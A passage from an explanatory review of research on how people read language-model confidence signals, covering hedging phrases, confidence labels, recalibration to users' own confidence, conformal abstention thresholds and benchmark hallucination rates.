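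The wording strongly affected what people believed with all three models, and so did length. People believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the analysis favoured no real difference. Both figures are low partly because the study used wording that was unrelated to whether the answer was right, so anyone who took it seriously raised or lowered their estimates at random.

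*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) suggests that people judge language-model answers most accurately when the answers are of medium length. Long answers brought no comparable benefit. Participants did best with correct medium-length answers, judging an estimated 81% of them accurately. They also judged correct answers more accurately than incorrect ones, which fits people's tendency to believe what they read.

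Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed the ratings from the second experiment to see what would happen if the wording reflected the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" for answers with a model confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" for those between 65% and 75%, and "sure" for those above 75%.

Matched wording reduced the discrimination gap by about a third for PaLM 2, by half for GPT-4o mini and by nearly two-thirds for GPT-3.5. It also narrowed the calibration gap for all three models, and with GPT-4o mini it left readers better calibrated than the model.

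These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the confidence thresholds that gave the best results on the same ratings. But averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the readers' AUROC was 0.649 and their ECE 0.203, still better than with default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations in a more or less certain tone instead of starting them with a fixed phrase, gave similar results.

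The simulation can't show how people would react over time to wording that matched the model's confidence, because every participant saw wording that was unrelated to it. People might come to rely on the phrases more if the phrases proved reliable, or they might stop noticing them.

Matched wording helped participants recognize doubtful answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate, because they didn't know enough to correct the doubtful ones. After judging each multiple-choice answer, participants chose one of their own, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. Those who saw GPT-3.5's answers were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model. When participants overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

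### One screenshot and one indicator

Companies are more likely to add a small label to an answer than to rewrite the whole explanation. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested such labels on a much larger group of people. They also surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and the results suggest demand for the labels: 79% rated knowing that a chatbot was not confident as highly important for health advice, and 59% did so for everyday questions. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways these users checked an answer.

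In the experiment, 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly each saw one screenshot of a question and a chatbot's reply. The researchers prepared a correct and an incorrect reply for each of three topics, and they don't name a model that wrote them:

- For a snake plant, the correct reply said to water it sparingly and keep it out of direct sun. The incorrect one recommended water every day and direct sunlight.
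- For a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons, the replies gave an acceleration of 2 or 8 metres per second squared.
- For labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, the replies gave a starting dose of 100 or 500 mg twice a day.

The screenshot had one of five indicators or none. Three showed confidence below the reply, as a plain label, a more prominent bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). The fourth showed only source icons. The fifth combined these icons with a phrase in the reply, such as "Plant experts agree" for high confidence or advice to double-check for low confidence. Participants looked at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds and rated the reply's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

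About 4,100 participants saw a randomly assigned indicator of high or low confidence. The average rating was 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. The averages for correct and incorrect replies round to the same two figures. The indicator therefore affected people's beliefs about as much as whether the reply was true.

This difference is small relative to the spread of the ratings. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random person who saw high confidence would give a higher rating than one who saw low confidence about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if confidence had no effect. Even among people who saw low confidence, the average rating was closer to "mostly accurate" than to "partially accurate".

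People rated the medical replies slightly lower than the others, at 3.60. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators also had less influence on medical questions, but the evidence is weak because they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level when they analyzed perceived accuracy.

Which indicator people saw also made little difference. After correction for multiple comparisons, perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between any two indicators, or between any indicator and none. The comparison with no indicator is a poor test, however, because each confidence condition mixed people who saw high confidence with people who saw low confidence. If high confidence made people believe the reply more and low confidence made them believe it less, the two effects would cancel out.

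Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the reply was correct. Trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale when the reply was correct and fell by 1.42 points when it was wrong. The type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, as might be expected once participants knew whether the reply was correct.

The confidence level still affected the change in trust. Averaged over correct and incorrect replies, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues interpret this as people punishing confident errors, and they suggest that developers err on the side of caution. But high confidence had generally given people a better first impression, so their trust had further to fall. The larger drop doesn't mean they ended up trusting the chatbot less than the low-confidence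 group did.

### What people take "85% confident" to mean

An indicator can also have a small effect because people don't agree on what it says. Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 about designs like the ones they later tested. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they had different ideas of what a confidence percentage measured. Suppose a reply makes 20 statements and carries the label "85% confident". The interviewees' readings would lead to very different conclusions:

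| What the reader takes 85% to mean | What the reader would conclude |
|---|---|
| The chance that the reply is correct | It is probably all right, with a 15% chance of an error |
| The share of the reply that is accurate | About three of the 20 statements are wrong |
| How closely the reply follows its source | It could be wrong even at 100%, if the source is wrong |
| The chatbot has already checked its answer | There is little need to check it again |

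Only the first reading matches what calibration measures. The last is the most dangerous because people who hold it treat a forecast as a guarantee. One interviewee said that if the chatbot was very confident, she would know it had double-checked its answer and wouldn't need to check it herself. Several people switched between readings during a single interview. Eight young people are too few to establish how common each reading is, but their answers show that a bare percentage is ambiguous.

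Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, percentages produced the least initial trust of all the indicators, slightly but significantly less than plain labels did. People who trusted the replies less may have been closer to the truth, since about half of the replies were wrong.

Everyone understands hedge words, but people attach different probabilities to them. For this reason, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compares its own scores for these words with both the median probability that people assign to each word and the spread around that median. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the correlation between two participants' average ratings of the nine combinations of wording and length was about 0.55 for the multiple-choice models and 0.34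 for GPT-4o mini, so people agreed moderately on which versions sounded more reliable. But correlation doesn't measure whether people gave similar ratings overall. Two readers' ratings can be perfectly correlated even if one takes "somewhat sure" to mean 50% and the other takes it to mean 80%.

A developer could make the number less ambiguous by saying what it refers to, for example "about 85 of 100 answers with this rating are correct". The interviewees asked for something similar, an explanation of how the chatbot had arrived at its figure. That statement would only be true after the developer had recalibrated the ratings on similar questions.

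### Why the effects differ in size

Steyvers and colleagues found that wording strongly affects belief, while Warren and colleagues found that confidence indicators hardly do. Part of the difference is statistical. Steyvers and colleagues computed AUROC separately for each participant, so it didn't matter if some people gave higher ratings than others. If Ann gives 80% to right answers and 70% to wrong ones, and Ben gives 50% and 40%, each separates right from wrong perfectly. But if Ann sees only a wrong answer and Ben only a right one, the wrong answer gets the higher rating. Warren and colleagues had only one rating per person, so these differences between people blurred every comparison. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, the difference between their ratings of correct and incorrect replies corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55, not far below the 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers and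 colleagues found for readers who saw default explanations.

Random differences between people can't explain why the average ratings moved so little, because they mostly cancel out in groups of this size. Contrast probably played a part. Someone who has read "I am sure" ten times will notice "I am not sure" on the eleventh answer, whereas someone who sees a single "high confidence" label can't tell whether the chatbot ever shows anything else. The contrast could also exaggerate the effect, because participants who repeatedly see the same three phrases may guess what the researchers are testing and respond accordingly.

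The rating scales also differed. Steyvers and colleagues asked for a probability, which is what a statement of confidence expresses. Warren and colleagues asked how accurate the reply was, on a scale with "partially accurate" in the middle. A person who thinks a dose is either exactly right or dangerously wrong has no obvious way to express that belief on this scale.

It is unclear whether placement explains the rest. A small label below an answer is easier to overlook than "I am not sure" at the start, but the indicator that put confidence into the reply itself did no better than the labels. Its wording, however, was much weaker than "I am not sure". In the gardening and maths replies, the doubt came only at the end and was about what other sources said. The reply about the block read "There may be disagreement in the math world", even though the question was about Newton's second law. Nobody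 has yet tested a plain "I am not sure" at the start of the answer in the one-screenshot design.

Ordinary use partly resembles both studies. People see many answers from the same chatbot, as in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, but they are often busy and any indicator is likely to be discreet. Over weeks, they can also learn how often confident answers are right, which participants in neither study could do. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants given such feedback would have learned to ignore the wording, because the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to whether the answers were right.

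## Whether showing confidence improves decisions

Better judgments of AI answers don't always lead to better decisions. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people's judgments improved but answer accuracy stayed the same. Studies of decisions therefore look at whether people accept wrong AI answers (overreliance) or reject correct ones (underreliance). *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates overreliance from trust, because people also rely on a system for other reasons, such as saving time. In the research it reviews, reliance depends on how likely the AI seems to be right, how likely people think they are to be right themselves, and how serious a mistake would be. A confidence signal gives information only about the first of these, which is a problem when the user has relevant information that the model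 lacks.

### When a calibrated number misleads

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that a sensible user may be unable to make the best decisions even when the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. A sensible user here is one who never trusts an answer less because the model's confidence, or their own, is higher.

Suppose a model gives every answer either 60% or 70% confidence, and the user either feels sure that the answer is right or doesn't. All four combinations are equally common, and the table shows how often the answers are right for each one.

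| Model's confidence | User feels sure | User doesn't feel sure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 70% | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Average | 70% | 60% | 65% |

Suppose a model gives some answers 60% confidence and others 70%, and both numbers are calibrated. Suppose also that answers that feel right to the user are right more often than the others. A user who feels sure can still have good reason to trust a 60% answer much more than a 70% one. This could happen if many of the 70% answers repeat popular misconceptions that the user shares, while the 60% answers are about the user's home town, where the user usually feels sure because they know the answer.

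We can calculate the loss from this with the checking rule from the first section. If a check counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong answer as a loss of 4, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 25%. With 100 answers of each kind, the best policy is to accept the two kinds that are right 90% of the time and check the other two. The total loss is then 280, with 200 from the checks and 80 from the 20 remaining errors.

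The sensible user can't follow this policy, because it means accepting a 60% answer and checking a 70% answer while feeling equally sure of both. The lowest total the rule allows is 380, which the user gets by checking only the 60% answers they feel unsure about. Checking everything gives a total of 400, so this user reduces the total by only 20, out of the 120 possible with both signals.

The problem disappears if the model's confidence a and the user's own confidence h satisfy a condition that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call human-alignment:

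P(right | a, h) ≤ P(right | a′, h′) whenever a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

If neither the user's confidence nor the model's goes down, the chance that the answer is right must not go down either. The example breaks this condition because, when the user feels sure, the chance is 90% at a model confidence of 60% but only 50% at a model confidence of 70%. When the condition holds, at least one of the best possible policies follows the sensible user's rule. If small violations remain, the upper limit on the loss is proportional to their size. In the example, that limit is 2.2 per answer, far above the actual loss of 0.25. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the user will find the best policy.

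A developer can create alignment by recalibrating the model's confidence separately for each level of the user's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, users would first report whether they feel sure. Where the model's original confidence is 60%, the tool would display 90% to users who feel sure and 30% to those who don't. Where it is 70%, the tool would display 50% and 90% respectively. This requires a set of answers marked right or wrong for each level of user confidence, and an interface that records users' own confidence before showing them the model's.

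### Tests of alignment with people

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the effect in an existing set of 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans. The participants dated paintings, detected sarcasm, recognised cities and guessed people's incomes, and stated their confidence before and after seeing advice from a classifier (not a language model). The advice improved their judgments on all four tasks, raising their AUROC for paintings, for example, from 0.727 to 0.820. But with advice, they outperformed the classifier alone only when recognising cities, the task with the best alignment. This evidence is weak because the four tasks also differ in many other ways, and the researchers called for an experiment that varies alignment within a single task.

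In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people play a card game with a simulated AI. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess.

The AI was perfectly calibrated in three of the groups, and the researchers varied the alignment by changing which cards people saw. In the poorly aligned group, people saw too few red cards when the pile held more red than the AI's confidence implied, and too many when it held less. As a result, their own confidence in red tended to be low when red was more likely. The largest violation of the alignment condition was 0.20 in this group, and 0.06 and 0.10 in the two better-aligned groups.

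When a participant's first guess was not the best one, the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. Alignment may not explain all of this difference. The researchers created misalignment by showing people misleading cards, and someone with misleading evidence may defend a bad guess more firmly than someone who was unlucky with a fair sample.

The fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because it saw the same misleading selection of cards as the poorly aligned group. The only difference was that the researchers had used data from earlier players to recalibrate the AI's confidence for each level of participants' confidence. This cut the largest violation from 0.20 to 0.12 and raised the share of best guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for an improvement was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had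 been wrong. Alignment therefore seems to help, but the only gain researchers have achieved by changing the confidence numbers alone is small.

According to *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), another benefit of alignment is that it makes the best policy easier to learn from experience. The proof assumes perfect alignment, but in data from two studies with people, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could still do better when only a weaker version held. The learner is idealised, and real users may learn differently.

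### Labels that point the right or the wrong way

People act on confidence labels. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was scripted rather than generated by a language model, and it was right on ten puzzles. In a pilot test, people working alone had solved about 26%.

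On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 points after they saw the advice. On seven others, the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The label showed medium confidence on the remaining five.

The next table compares harmful responses with helpful ones. A value above 1 means that the harmful response was more common.

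| Label | Switching from a right answer to wrong advice, compared with keeping the right answer | Keeping a wrong answer, compared with switching to right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 |

High confidence made people more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice, although most still kept it. Low confidence had a larger effect. People who started with a wrong answer usually kept it even when the advice was right.

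The puzzles themselves probably account for some of these differences, because each label appeared on different puzzles, in an order that was the same for everyone. If the labels were the only cause, people should have followed wrong advice least when it was labeled low confidence, but they followed it least when it was labeled medium confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues describe the two sets of puzzles as calibrated and miscalibrated, but the sets differ in discrimination. The AUROC is 1 in the set where correct answers were labeled with higher confidence than wrong ones, and 0 in the set where they were labeled with lower confidence. Real confidence signals fall between these extremes, so users shouldn't expect a 20-point gain from an actual product. Every participant saw labels, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the labels and how much came from the advice itself, which was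 right about twice as often as people were on their own.

### Hedges, highlighted words and argument maps

The most encouraging result for language models involves first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine that expressed uncertainty in different ways. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), reports that first-person hedges made participants rely less on wrong answers and that impersonal wording worked less well. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) cite the same experiment as evidence that first-person hedges lower trust and raise users' accuracy.

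Villavicencio and colleagues borrowed many of its measures to find out whether more detailed signals work better. They recruited 192 Americans with college degrees and no medical job, and gave each of them eight difficult medical questions with two possible answers. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half the questions, and could follow its links or search the web before deciding. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty. The others saw one of three displays:

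- a bar with one uncertainty figure for the whole answer, which the model had stated itself
- a map of the arguments for and against the answer (the "relation level"), each with its own stated uncertainty
- the answer with uncertain words shaded red, based on the token probabilities

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
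| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Argument map | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved people's accuracy. With about 48 people per group, the study could have missed a small improvement, but every group shown a confidence display scored slightly below the group shown the plain answer. Shading the words made people significantly more likely to accept an answer, by about 6 percentage points whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy barely changed because accepting more wrong answers offset the gain from accepting more right ones.

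They cancel out only because half the answers were wrong. On a question with two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one leaves the right one, so if the AI is right with probability q,

final accuracy = q × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − q) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

With q = 0.9 and the same behaviour, the shaded words would raise accuracy from about 79% to 84%, but only because people would accept more answers from a model that was usually right. They would still be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

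People shown the argument map clicked a link for 32% of answers, compared with 56% for those with no display, and web searches fell from 34% to 25%. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain, because the paper also reports click rates for the map group of 12% on right answers and 20% on wrong ones, which can't average 32%. Participants also reported relying more on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the map may have let people judge the answer without outside sources. But participants took about as long as those with no display, so the map did not offer the advantage of keeping accuracy steady for less work.

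Checking less also did no measurable harm, probably because checking wasn't very effective here. One participant said they verified answers carefully on the web and were very confident in the results, but they got half the questions right.

The signals may also have been weak. The researchers deliberately didn't limit the questions to ones with good uncertainty figures, so the study tests what people would get from common methods with an older model. A better signal in the same displays might help more.

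### Aids for checking an answer

A developer can make an answer easier to check instead of telling users how likely it is to be right. Irons and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with 162 people, who judged facts that GPT-OSS:20B had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% were wrong, because the researchers had prompted the model to produce plausible false ones. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had an explanation written by the same model.

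The last two columns of the table follow from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, taking the share of wrong facts as exactly 30%.

| Aid | Time per correct judgment | Accuracy | Facts accepted | Wrong facts accepted | Right facts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

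The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, but the kinds of errors differed greatly. People who read the explanation almost never rejected a right fact, but they missed most of the wrong ones. People who read the paragraphs spent 13 seconds less per judgment and missed the fewest wrong facts, but they also rejected more right ones, perhaps because the three paragraphs didn't always include the relevant sentence.

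All three groups were about equally sure of their judgments, so people could not tell this from how sure they felt. The group that read explanations also trusted the AI that had extracted the facts more, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups.

However, the experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers had asked the model to justify the answer, and its explanations mostly did so, though they sometimes objected to a wrong one. Steyvers and colleagues obtained their explanations in a similar way. Explanations might help people more if the model were told to look for errors or to argue both sides. Irons and colleagues mention earlier work in which arguments for and against a claim reduced overreliance but did not eliminate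 it.

The aids made no significant difference to accuracy on simple facts, such as where a study took place, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with the explanation. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the idea that a short excerpt or explanation leaves out material a reader needs to judge a summary.

### Advice chosen to be wrong

In an experiment on overreliance by Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and colleagues, people could answer a question or say "I don't know". The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that with AI advice, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying people for right answers barely helped. 0dev's *Study*, a short online summary and a weak source, identifies the model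 as Step 3.5 Flash.

The experiment deliberately gave people only wrong advice, so it measures how they respond when the AI makes a mistake. It doesn't estimate the harm from ordinary use, because someone who does terribly here by accepting nearly all the advice would do very well if nearly all of it were right.

The fall in "I don't know" responses is more informative than the drop in accuracy. Assuming "I don't know" was scored as not right, people without AI answered 56% of the time and got about half of those answers right. With AI, they answered 97% of the time and got fewer than one in ten right. Without advice, many people had recognised that they didn't know. Users need to combine that awareness with a confidence signal, but a single fluent wrong answer seems to have been enough to override it.

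### What people learn from errors

In everyday use, people can also learn from mistakes they notice. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, and the researchers planted one, three or five errors in either the easiest or the hardest ones. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

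The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People therefore learned in the right direction, but not nearly enough. A chance of success of 90% is worth 45 cents to someone who cares only about average profit, and a chance of 50% is worth 25 cents. The bids fell by 6 cents where this calculation implies a fall of 20. (Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may be why the bids were low overall. It doesn't explain so clearly why they changed so little.)

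The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not significant. Participants also had unusually good conditions for learning, since they saw the result of every attempt and a summary of the error rate. Chatbot users mostly have to find errors themselves and can miss some.

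Experts who get quick feedback can learn much more. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz tournament for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. On bonus questions, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and made a final choice.

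The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always choosing the better of the two agents' answers would have scored 77.6%, so the players contributed knowledge of their own. The confidence scores contributed very little, since players cited them as the reason for only 2.2% of their decisions, and those decisions were right 52.3% of the time. Each developer produced confidence scores differently, so 90% from one agent wasn't comparable to 90% from another.

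Over the tournament, the teams got better at choosing the right agent when the two disagreed, from 27.1% of the time to 75.0%. The questions changed from round to round, so some of the improvement may have come from easier choices. But players also learned which agents were good, despite starting with no information about them, and the order in which they picked agents for their teams largely matched the agents' performance.

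An agent's agreement swayed teams more than the confidence scores did, sometimes harmfully. When a team's first answer was wrong and one agent agreed with it, the team failed to adopt a correct answer from the other agent 64.5% of the time, compared with a reported 3.9% overall. The alignment condition can fail in cases like this, because the agent's agreement makes players surer of a wrong answer.

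### Raising accuracy or only moving acceptance

A design improves decisions when it makes people treat right and wrong answers differently. The table sorts the designs by what they changed.

| Design | Compared with | Acceptance or checking | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge (Kim and colleagues) | AI answers without a hedge | Less reliance on wrong answers | Higher |
| Confidence recalibrated to the user's own (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez) | The original confidence | – | About 2 points more best guesses |
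| Labels that point the right way (Fregosi and colleagues) | Labels that point the wrong way | Follows the label | Gain of 20 points instead of 2 |
| Shaded words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | No display | More acceptance of right and wrong answers | No clear change |
| Argument map (Villavicencio and colleagues) | No display | Less outside checking | No clear change |
| Three paragraphs (Irons and colleagues) | Full article | Less acceptance | No clear change, in less time |
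| AI explanation (Irons and colleagues) | Full article | Much more acceptance | No clear change overall; more errors missed |

With language-model answers, only the hedging phrase raised accuracy compared with showing no uncertainty, and the gain came from one kind of question. The other two gains came from experiments with a card game and a scripted adviser. It is too early to conclude that a phrase works better than a number, because the whole-answer confidence bar, which didn't help, also used a different model's confidence and was tested on a smaller sample.

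Accuracy can also be the wrong measure when one kind of error is worse than another. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, 30% of the facts were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the group with AI explanations would have been the most accurate, at about 95%, compared with 90% for the full article and 84% for the three paragraphs. But a user could reach 95% by accepting everything unread. If accepting a wrong fact is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the errors in 100 judgments would be as bad as about 22 wrongly rejected facts with the full article, 25 with the paragraphs, 32 with the explanation and 50 with no check at all. The choice between the article and the paragraphs would then depend on whether the article's slightly better result was worth the extra reading time.

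## Sending uncertain answers to human reviewers

A company that runs an AI service can use the model's confidence to decide how to handle each answer, instead of showing the confidence to users. The software gives the model's answer when confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a person. Users then don't have to interpret a number, but the company has to choose the threshold, and its reviewers have to do better than the model on the cases they receive.

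### Fewer answers, fewer errors

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the model answers. If the signal predicts errors, raising the threshold also lowers the error rate among those answers. The table shows both effects for the 1,000 answers from the first section, 100 of which were wrong.

| Signal | Model answers | Error rate among its answers | Passed to people | Right answers among those passed on |
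|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or A | 1,000 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| B, answering only at 97.5% | 800 | 2.5% | 200 | 120 |
| D, answering only at 100% | 600 | 0% | 400 | 300 |
| A perfect signal | 900 | 0% | 100 | 0 |

With signal A, the company can only let the model answer every case or none. Signal B cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.5%, but the company can't go lower without sending every case to reviewers, because B gives the 20 remaining errors the same confidence as the 780 remaining correct answers. Signal D can cut the error rate to zero, but it requires twice as many reviews as B.

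Even a perfect signal has to hold some answers back. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum. If a model is wrong at a rate μ and the company wants an error rate of at most α among the answers it gives, the model must abstain on at least this share of cases:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

For an error rate of μ = 10% and a target of α = 2.5%, the minimum share of answers to send to reviewers is 7.7%, or 77 of the 1,000. B has to send 200 to reach the same target. The minimum rises quickly for weaker models. On a test of recognising names in text, with a target of 10%, the minimum was 15.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model with a 24% error rate and 35.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model with a 42% error rate.

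Passing a case on doesn't make the final answer right, of course. The effect on overall accuracy is

change = share passed on × (reviewers' accuracy − model's accuracy)

with both accuracies measured on the cases passed on. B's 200 doubtful answers are right 60% of the time. If reviewers get 90% of those cases right, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 96%. If they get only half of them right, it falls to 88%, and the company has paid for 200 reviews to make its service worse.

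### Choosing a threshold from marked answers

A company doesn't know its true error rates, so it must choose the threshold from a sample of marked answers. The threshold that works best in the sample may do so only by chance. Conformal methods add a small margin to allow for this, with a proof of what the margin guarantees.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied such a method to Google's Gemini Pro. Their confidence score was the number of repeated answers that agreed, with the model itself judging which ones matched. Given n marked questions, the method tries each threshold and counts W, the questions that the system would answer and get wrong. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

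(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next question as one the system will get wrong. With Signal B and all 1,000 answers marked, W is 20 if the system answers only the 800 questions in the upper group, so the left side is 21/1,001, or 2.1%. The system may therefore answer those 800 questions under a target of 2.5%, but none under a target of 2%. If the company had marked only 100 answers and found two errors in the upper group, the left side would be 3/101, or 3.0%, which exceeds even the 2.5% target. For a target of 1%, the company needs at least 99 marked answers before the system may answer anything.

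By the theorem, the chance of a wrong answer to the next question is then at most α. This chance is an average over everything left to chance, including which questions were in the marked sample, so it is not a guarantee about any one answer. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are about geography and 100 are about drug doses. The system could give 2 wrong answers on geography and 18 on doses and still have an error rate of 2%.

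The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the particular threshold the company got will meet the target error rate, because an unlucky sample can produce a bad threshold. For a target of 2.5%, the basic theorem ensures only that the chance of a true error rate of 25% or more is at most 10%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions that hold with high probability for the particular sample drawn, but these need a larger margin, so the model abstains more often.

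The error rate in the theorem is also a share of all questions, not just the answered ones. For B it is 2%, although 2.5% of the answers users receive are wrong. A system that answers only 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong also has an error rate of 2% by this definition, but 20% of the answers its users receive are wrong. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues that safe use requires controlling the error rate among accepted answers. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the separate statistical problem of how to control that rate.

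And the guarantee covers only errors. As *Pause and Reflect* (2026) points out, a system that always abstains meets the bound too.

In tests with Gemini Pro, now an old model, the method kept errors within the chosen limit. It abstained less often than a method based on token probabilities on a set of questions with long answers, and the two were about equal on TriviaQA.

### When the questions change

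The proof assumes that the marked questions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning any order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same stream of questions meet this condition, but questions about a product released after the company marked its sample do not.

Suppose such a change lowers the accuracy of B's upper group from 97.5% to 90%. The system still answers the same 800 questions out of 1,000 but now gets 80 wrong, which is 8% of all questions against a target of 2.5%. The software doesn't show the increase in errors because the confidence scores look the same as before.

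Researchers have proposed two ways to handle shifting data. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) describes a variant of the method that remains valid under gradual drift or a sudden change, and reports simulations of both. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) instead adjusts the threshold continually as feedback comes in. This approach controlled the error rate among answered questions for GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1, even when the questions shifted. However, it depends on feedback, and a user who believes a wrong answer is unlikely to report it.

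### How often frontier models decline to answer

A model can also abstain without an outside threshold. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how well current models do this. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Each has a short, exact answer that only an expert would be likely to know. The models work without search or other tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

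The benchmark reports two measures of this, besides plain accuracy:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not answered)

The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't give the right one. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

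In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a program that never answered would have come fourth. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right, but its hallucination rate was 81%. By April 2026, the best net score had risen from 4.8 to 33, according to Artificial Analysis, although higher accuracy did not always come with a lower hallucination rate. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and had a net score of 20, so it must have got 37% wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 86%. In September, GPT-6 Astra led the same version of the test with a net score of 44.

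Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54 and has a hallucination rate of 11%. Solving x − 0.11 × (1 − x) = 0.54 gives its accuracy, x, as about 59%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered or partly right | Hallucination rate |
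|---|---|---|---|---|
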